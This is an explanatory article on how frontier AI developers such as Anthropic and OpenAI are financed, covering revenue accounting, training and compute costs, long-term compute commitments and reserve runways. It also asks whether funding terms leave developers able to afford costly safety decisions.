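# How frontier AI development is paid for, and what its funding does to safety decisions

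## What does it mean to fund a frontier AI developer sustainably?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies that build these models spend heavily on compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run them. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a running collection of data from the research organization Epoch AI. Developers commit to much of this capacity years ahead, before they know what customers will pay. Until revenue covers these costs, someone has to fund the difference, and the terms of that funding may affect what a developer can do when it finds that a new model is dangerous.

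### The developers and where their money comes from

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The public offering was worth $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

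OpenAI is still private, with a nonprofit foundation in its ownership structure. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). For now, its money comes from customers and private investors. Customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

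Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are funded by their parent companies' profits and do not need to raise money themselves. Google also owns the chips and cloud its models run on. But even these parents' spending is approaching the cash their businesses bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter.

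xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a figure that appears in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their revenue comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for companies and governments, license fees and, indirectly, their cloud and advertising businesses. Some have gone public and now have shareholders to satisfy, according to *Part II* of aiproem's newsletter series on China's language models. The Chinese developers also spend less. Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even so, Zhipu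 lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, which The Politic's *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China* attributes to surging research and computing costs.

### The life of a model, in payments

A model costs money well before it earns any. Researchers first run many experiments to find out which data and methods work. The developer then pays for the final training run, the large computation that produces the model it will release, and tests the result. After the release, customers pay by subscription or by usage. Every answer uses compute that the developer must own or rent, so the cost of serving customers rises with sales. Then a better model appears, from the same developer or a rival, and customers move to it. To have its own successor ready by then, the developer must pay for it while the current model is still on sale.

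Millbrook is an invented developer with one model on the market and another in preparation. Last year it spent $50 million developing the model it now sells. Sales began this year at $10 million a month and grew steadily to $40 million in December.

| Millbrook's year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 300 |
| Compute rented to serve customers | −100 |
| Commission to a cloud partner | −20 |
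| Salaries and other running costs | −30 |
| One year's share of the cost of its own chips | −20 |
| Experiments and training for the next model | −100 |
| **Operating profit** | **30** |

Taken alone, the present model is a success, because it cost Millbrook $50 million to develop and brought in $130 million after the costs of selling and serving it. The year's profit is much smaller because the year's costs also include the successor. If the successor had cost $200 million, Millbrook would have reported a loss of $70 million with the same customers and product. An investor could reasonably see that loss as an investment or a warning, depending on how well the successor is likely to sell.

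### Reading the accounts

Millbrook's revenue for the year was $300 million. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, and Millbrook's was $480 million, twelve times its December revenue. Customers have already paid the $300 million, but they will pay $480 million over the next twelve months only if sales stay at December's level.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Its run-rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, but its actual third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion annualized. The gap can be wider when a run-rate is compared with revenue for a full calendar year. Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025,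 when it was citing a run-rate above $9 billion, according to 董 (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg. In October 2026, OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue for the year, half the run-rate it hoped to reach by the end of December.

Sales through cloud companies also complicate revenue figures. A third of Millbrook's sales, $100 million, go through a partner that keeps $20 million as commission. Millbrook can report gross revenue of $300 million and list the commission as a cost, or report net revenue of $280 million with the commission already deducted. Its profit is $30 million either way.

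Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the difference caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. In September, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. It was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method, and the higher number came from an attempt to give investors a figure comparable with Anthropic's (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). 董 reports that investors who tried to convert the figures concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. Any ranking of the two companies by revenue is therefore rough.

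Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and capital spending. Millbrook paid $100 million for its chips in January and expects to use them for five years, so it deducts only $20 million of the price from this year's operating profit. It deducts the full $100 million from this year's free cash flow. Ignoring tax, Millbrook had an operating profit of $30 million and a free cash flow of minus $50 million.

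A developer can also report an operating loss while its operations bring in more cash than they use. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and then returned to a loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's prospectus for losses of $693 million in the first half of the year and $567 million in the third quarter. Over those nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to the research firm Sacra, though that figure is before capital spending and so is not free cash flow. The loss and the cash figure differ partly because the third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations.

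Companies also publish "adjusted" results, which leave out costs they choose to exclude. Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $2.463 billion for the third quarter, but a loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules. Press comparisons tend to set that $567 million loss beside OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion, which is an adjusted figure, so they compare two different measures.

Millbrook still has to cover the $50 million it spent beyond its income. It could take on debt. With a loan at 10 percent, for example, it would owe $5 million a year in interest and the full $50 million on a fixed date, whether or not the next model sells. Or it could raise equity by selling shares. If investors pay $50 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million, the price put on the whole company including the new money, they own a tenth of the company. Millbrook never has to repay these investors,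 who expect the company to grow in value and lose their money if it fails. If the lender or shareholder also sells Millbrook chips or cloud capacity, the arrangement is supplier financing.

A convertible note begins as a loan and can turn into shares, so the company's obligation grows on paper as its shares become more valuable. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Most of that loss came from this effect, with about $94 billion being an accounting adjustment to financing agreements rather than money Anthropic spent.

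A share usually carries both a claim on profits (cash-flow rights) and a say in how the company is run (control rights), but a company can sell the claim on profits and keep control. Anthropic has done this to an unusual degree, as its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. The chip and cloud companies that paid $26.0 billion in November hold shares with a full claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any claim on profits. A funder without votes can still have influence if the developer needs its next payment.

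### Two tests of sustainability

A frontier AI developer's funding is *financially sustainable* if its income, plus any money funders are willing to add, covers the cost of its current AI model and the next one. The developer does not have to be profitable. OpenAI could lose $10 billion a quarter and still meet this definition for as long as investors chose to cover the loss.

A funding model is *sustainable for safety* if the developer can still afford to make a costly safety decision. A costly safety decision is a choice to delay an AI model, restrict it, test it further or not build it, or to spend on safety instead of something else. A developer can meet either standard without meeting the other.

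Suppose Millbrook sells its shares, covers the $50 million gap and enters the new year with $40 million in the bank. Its second model is ready, and investors have agreed to pay for a third as soon as the second is on sale, so the company is financially sustainable. Then its testers discover that the second model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network, and the engineers need four months to fix it. Meanwhile, customers leave for newer rivals, and sales of the old model fall from $40 million a month to $25 million. Millbrook's bills stay at $40 million a month because most of them are compute commitments, which are contracts for future capacity that the buyer must often pay for even if it goes unused. The shortfall of $15 million a month empties the bank account before the end of the third month. Because the investors' money arrives only after a release, Millbrook can pay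 for its third model only by releasing the second one unrepaired.

If Millbrook instead had a donor who gave it $200 million without conditions, it could pay the $60 million cost of the same delay and have $140 million left. But its third model would cost $300 million, which neither its customers nor the donor would provide. Millbrook would be sustainable for safety but financially unsustainable. The safety advantage would also be temporary, because a developer that cannot build another frontier model will soon have no frontier model to make safety decisions about.

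Millbrook's trouble in the first case came from fixed bills and customers who were free to leave, and Anthropic has both. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of its compute bill regardless of use, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote of its commitments. But its reserves are far larger than Millbrook's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand before its listing and $70 billion of compute and infrastructure spending due over the following twelve months. On those numbers, Anthropic could have met a year of such commitments with no sales.

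So the answer depends on the size of the decision. A developer may be able to afford a two-week postponement, or even a lost year, but not giving up a line of models that two decades of contracts depend on. Being able to pay is also different from being willing to. Mowshowitz, who counted the $131 billion, thought after reading the same prospectus that Anthropic was understating its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

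## What does frontier development cost, and where does the money go?

A frontier developer spends most of its money on compute. The final training run accounts for less than half of research spending, and research is only part of a developer's total costs. Public discussion of costs tends to focus on the final run, and estimates for the most expensive runs now reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

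### Estimating the cost of a final training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it was released.

The chips are still useful after a training run ends, so Cottier and colleagues calculate the run's hardware cost as the value the hardware loses during the run. They start from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, and assume that this hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year because newer chips do more work per dollar.

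If Millbrook starts a training run on all its $100 million of chips a year after buying them, they are worth about $72 million by then. The formula for the run is then:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × fraction of a year × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run begins. (Over a full year the hardware loses 28 percent, because each month's loss comes off a smaller value.) A 90-day run therefore costs Millbrook about $5.8 million, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues calculate the electricity cost by multiplying the price of power by the running time and the power the chips draw, with an allowance for cooling and other data center overheads.

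GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows the same gap between the cost of using hardware and the cost of buying it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final training run cost $40 million, on hardware that cost about $800 million to acquire. The lower figure better measures what the run used up, but someone had to finance the $800 million before the run could start.

The inputs are uncertain. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, takes the number of chips and the length of a run from the developer's own disclosures or from press reports that the researchers consider credible. For models trained on Google's own chips, the researchers had to estimate what the chips cost to produce.

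As a check, the researchers also priced each run as if the developer had rented the chips from a cloud company, multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by the hourly rent. The results were about twice as high on average, which they expected, since most developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. The growth rates were similar, with costs rising 2.4 times a year from 2016 by the first method (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 times a year by the second. Because both methods use the same chip-hours, their agreement is evidence about prices but does little to confirm the length of each run.

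### Three years after GPT-4

Epoch AI has separately put the growth rate since 2020 at about 3.5 times a year. Both this rate and the rate of 2.4 times a year date from 2024, and GPT-4 is a convenient starting point for testing them. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $41 million (the 2024 paper's figure is $40 million). Three years of growth from $41 million would bring the most expensive run to about $570 million at 2.4 times a year (41 × 2.4³), or about $1.8 billion at 3.5 times a year.

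The observed rise is smaller than either projection. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch's database and finds that its cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to around $410 million in 2023 dollars. Over those three years and four months, the cost about doubled each year. The slower projection would have reached about $760 million by then.

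Part of the shortfall may come from missing data. Our World in Data pointed out in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no estimate of the computation used to train them, and that many of those are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from Anthropic. Because of the missing estimates, the true record for training computation could be higher than the known one, but not lower.

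The record for training computation has also risen since July, to an estimated 940 septillion calculations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of 2025 models by dividing the number of calculations by the speed the chips actually achieve, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rent. By this formula, GPT-6 Astra's training would cost about $2.1 billion on Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour. Epoch's preferred method tends to give about half the rental figure, and newer chips would lower it further, so a comparable estimate is probably under $1 billion. That rough estimate fits cost growth of 2.4 times a year much better than 3.5 times, which would have meant more than $3 billion by September.

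### Research beyond the final run

Besides running experiments, researchers generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much research compute went to final training runs at three developers, including the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
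| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch estimate, in which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research compute from the documents each published when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final runs with the rental formula, using rents from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because a company pays for research months before it releases a model, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

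MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 percent, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Z.ai's research figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers. If it did much of the research on its own machines, the final runs' share was below 12.3 percent. All three figures are shares of spending. The final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

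Even with these uncertainties, experiments and other research took much more compute than Epoch had assumed two years before. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute in total as on final training runs. The figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's total includes work toward later models.

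A developer saves little by canceling a final training run, because most of the budget goes elsewhere. If OpenAI had canceled all its final runs in 2024, it would have saved about a tenth of its research compute budget and still owed its researchers their salaries.

Outsiders may soon have better numbers than these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

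### Compute, staff and everything else

The most complete comparison of whole-company spending covers the same two Chinese developers and Anthropic. Epoch AI divided their 2025 spending into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and other costs. The totals include pay in shares but exclude financing costs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
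|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| **Total spending** | **$9.7 billion** | **$314 million** | **$312 million** |

All three companies spend more than half of their money on compute. They differ most in what they spend on serving customers, and Z.ai had few customers, with only $27 million of revenue in the period.

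The Chinese figures come from listing documents. Anthropic's are less certain, because Epoch AI took them from press reports about the company's projections in December 2025. According to the reports, Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent, meaning that it spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. From this, Epoch estimated that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Adding research brings the estimate for the year's compute to $6.8 billion, close to the little over $7 billion that Anthropic's later accounts imply.

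### Anthropic's bill in 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Both companies' compute spending has grown faster than the cost of the most expensive known training run. Some of the additional spending went to serving customers.

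How much went to research is harder to establish, because the published figures conflict. Citing Anthropic's October prospectus, Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of answering customers' requests, was $2.4 billion, and that computing and infrastructure for research on future models cost $9.7 billion. Kahn also reported that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. But revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, which is only $1.35 for every dollar of those two costs combined ($12.1 billion).

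The two-dollar figure covers only the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs, a ratio of 2.08. Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency", according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The compute costs include more than serving customers, as Sacra's *Anthropic* notes, so the ratio does not show the profit on each sale. The ratios for other quarters can be calculated from the revenue and compute totals that Tully and Sacra give.

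| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

For the first half of 2026 as a whole, Anthropic earned about $1.82 per dollar of compute.

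These totals also suggest that the $9.7 billion probably includes research costs other than compute, such as pay. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.9 billion for all purposes in the first half, and research compute alone cannot have cost more than that. A safer estimate subtracts the $2.4 billion cost of revenue from the $8.9 billion, which means at least $6.5 billion of compute, nearly three quarters of the total, went to research and other uses besides serving paying customers.

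In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent and compute costs by 78 percent. Anthropic had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, says this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The ratio of revenue to compute costs can therefore fall because Anthropic pays more for compute, even if its models run as efficiently as before.

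Much of the money goes to hardware, whoever owns the data center. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. For training runs, Cottier and colleagues attributed 44 percent of the combined hardware and energy cost to AI chips, 29 percent to the rest of the server and 17 percent to networking. Most of the rest was electricity.

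### What pushes costs up

AI agents now write code for researchers and can run experiments for them, so the number of experiments a company runs depends less on how many people it employs. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but the agents still use chips that could be earning revenue or training a model.

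Reinforcement learning is another growing use of compute. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Most of the compute goes to generating the attempts. A model generates text piece by piece, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning uses less. At 10 percent instead of 25, the same number of calculations takes two and a half times as many chip-hours, and the rent rises in proportion.

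Staff pay is a large cost, though smaller than compute. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of that cost including pay in shares, and 19 to 33 percent without it. The researchers assumed typical total pay of $330,000 a year, with a wide range because the value of employees' shares was hard to judge. Paying staff in shares reduces a company's reported profit but doesn't use its cash, so staff are easier to pay than a cloud supplier when cash is short.

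### What pulls them down

Epoch's depreciation rate assumes that chips deliver about 38 percent more computation per dollar each year. The recent gains have been larger for running agents. The world's capacity for that work grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A developer that rents the newest chips can therefore increase the number of customers it serves by more than the increase in its computing power.

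Better algorithms also save money, because they reach the same result with fewer calculations. For example, when customers repeatedly send the same long document, a developer can store its model's work on the text instead of repeating it.

So far these savings have slowed the growth of training costs without reversing it. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010, while Epoch estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The periods and sets of models differ, but the gap suggests that each calculation has become much cheaper and that developers have responded by buying many more.

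Companies behind the frontier can also save money by copying the leaders. They can read the leaders' publications, study how a leading model behaves, or train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Even knowing that something is possible helps companies decide where to look.

If copying replaced most experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and it was much less clear at MiniMax once they excluded video models. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Total spending differed much more clearly, with OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024 about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. It is unknown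 how much of that difference copying explains.

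## Why has paying for it become more pressing?

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts to spend about $900 billion, mostly on compute, and it must pay $70.7 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Its customers have promised it far less. OpenAI plans to spend on a similar scale, and its revenue stopped growing in the autumn.

### Long contracts for compute, short ones for customers

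A developer has to arrange large amounts of compute in advance, because someone first has to build the data center and install the chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, which the data center company TeraWulf will deliver during 2027 and 2028.

Construction on this scale needs outside money, and the developer's contract helps raise it. Epoch AI explains that a long-term commitment to lease gives banks, insurers and credit funds predictable payments to lend against, with the chips and buildings as collateral. The commitment would be worth much less to these lenders if the developer could withdraw it at will, so some of Anthropic's long contracts have take-or-pay terms, under which it may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

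Anthropic's customers mostly don't commit to future spending. Usage-based fees brought in $26.3 billion of its $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. According to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned in June 2026. Even if all of that came in within a year, it would cover only 15 percent of the compute payments due by September 2027.

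So far, customers who are free to leave have bought more instead. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. But customers without contracts can also cut their usage quickly. Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter increase. Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

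### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose quickly in the autumn of 2026, partly because they measured different things.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| September 7 | $517 billion | Computing capacity secured over eleven months |
| October 26 | At least $475 billion | Future purchases from cloud companies |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Those purchases plus leases of chips |
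| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September 30 |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, updated |

The September figure comes from a headline on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that also published 鲍's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026). Kahn drew both October figures from the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That version left the total blank, so readers had to add up the parts. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion from the same document.

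Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week later. Much of the apparent increase from $750 billion to $895.4 billion may therefore reflect a more complete count, although some of it was new spending. Rijo found that the commitment to Google's cloud had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that week. Only the two November totals are directly comparable, and they differ by $5.5 billion.

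About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments belongs to arrangements that have termination rights or that start only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, xAI's parent, shows how much a termination right can matter. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The payments from October 2026 onward would total $40 billion, but Anthropic would pay only about $3.75 billion if it gave notice then.

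The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Its firm obligations on November 2 could thus be as low as $682 billion, while its payments could exceed $1 trillion if every arrangement went ahead.

For the next few years, the payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Dividing each sum by the number of years it covers gives the average annual bill for that period.

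| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. Its contracts alone will raise that to $71 billion in the first year and then to nearly three times the third-quarter rate. Average contracted spending is low after 2030, but it is probably a poor guide to what Anthropic will spend then, since the company has years left to sign more contracts.

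### How long the money would last

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and its other bills, so it would need its reserves if growth stopped. A rough calculation of how long they would last rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year from October 2026.
- Anthropic pays for compute on the November 10 schedule, at the average rate within each period. It cancels nothing, signs nothing new and rents no compute outside these contracts.
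- Other cash costs stay at $18.4 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs were $14.5 billion without pay in shares and donation charges, and compute took $9.9 billion of that. The remaining $4.6 billion, multiplied by four, gives the annual figure.
- Reserves start at $248.6 billion. This is the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the listing, treated as the balance at the start of October, plus the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised from its share sales in November, before fees.
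- Anthropic does not borrow, pay tax, earn interest or repay its convertible notes in cash.

In the first year, Anthropic would spend $21 billion more than it took in. The shortfall would then widen to about $68 billion a year as the larger compute payments began. At the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $7 billion left.

The same method gives the date at which the money would run out if revenue fell immediately and never recovered.

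| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Without the share sales | With the share sales |
|---|---|---|
| $67.8 billion (no growth) | May 2029 | About $7 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| $33.9 billion (half) | June 2028 | August 2029 |
| Nothing | January 2028 | December 2028 |

The no-growth result is sensitive to small changes. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter. Another year at that rate, on top of its long contracts, would cost $20 billion and use up the reserves in about October 2030. If revenue instead stayed at the $81 billion run-rate Anthropic reported for the end of October, the company would have about $63 billion left at the end of 2030. Canceling contracts would also make the money last longer, while the arrangements outside the total would use it up sooner. Nolan puts Anthropic's resources before the listing higher, at $146.6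 billion, but this includes a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay if it used it.

Anthropic is therefore in no danger of missing a payment soon, even if its revenue stops growing. The difficult period begins in late 2027, when it will need about $136 billion of revenue a year, twice its third-quarter rate, to cover its compute and other costs without drawing on reserves. It would get there with two more quarters of 47 percent growth, or four of 19 percent.

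The calculation probably overstates how calm a period without growth would be, because shareholders and lenders would react long before the money ran out. Epoch AI notes that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would perform through changes in technology, competition or regulation, because its revenue has grown very quickly but has no long record of stability. If lenders concluded that growth had ended, Anthropic would find it harder to finance the next round of data centers even while it still had plenty of cash.

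### OpenAI's shortfall

OpenAI has to raise more money to carry out its plans. In July 2026, it projected a free cash flow of minus $278 billion for 2026 through 2030. 鲍, relaying the Financial Times' report on an OpenAI presentation, gives the main components:

| OpenAI's projection, 2026 to 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −856 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | −262 |
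| **Free cash flow** | **−278** |

On these numbers, compute alone would cost slightly more than customers would pay over the five years. OpenAI's $856 billion is a spending plan that ends in 2030, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion is for contracts that run to 2045, and only about half of it falls before the end of 2030.

OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion in February, but its July deck put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The projected cash deficit still shrank from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, which 鲍 attributes partly to better-than-expected sales. The forecast has revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77 percent growth a year.

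OpenAI's run-rate revenue has since fallen behind its internal projections. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below what the company had projected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This implies a projection of roughly $62 billion. The Wall Street Journal attributed the shortfall to a disappointing debut for GPT-6.2 and to customers not increasing their spending, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). However, two months is a short time, and revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. OpenAI told the Journal that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

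The losses leave little time for those businesses to grow. Landymore puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so the company spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. The adjusted loss of $10.9 billion was also larger than revenue. Pejic calculates that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which matches the $13.5 billion figure.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expected in the summer that this money could run out as early as 2028. A later forecast is consistent with that date. *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) cites The Information for expected cash outflows of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI had once projected an outflow of that size for 2028. Spending $85 billion over those two years would leave $37 billion of the $122 billion for 2028, ignoring any cash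 OpenAI already had. If the five-year deficit is still $278 billion, OpenAI would need about $64 billion a year for the remaining three years, so the $37 billion would last until around the middle of 2028.

OpenAI will want new money well before then, and investors have become more cautious. In September, it was discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion and pushing for more. By December, Pejic called $1.25 trillion a reduced target and doubted that a public listing would come near it. Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering the amount it wanted to raise. At the outflow expected for 2027, $20 billion would last six months.

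A stock market listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors, but it has postponed the one planned for the autumn. It cited public concern about the risks of rapid AI development. Some investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI also worried about whether the market would reasonably value a company that was still losing money. Pejic adds that interest rates have risen and that Anthropic's listing gave investors a stronger company to compare OpenAI with.

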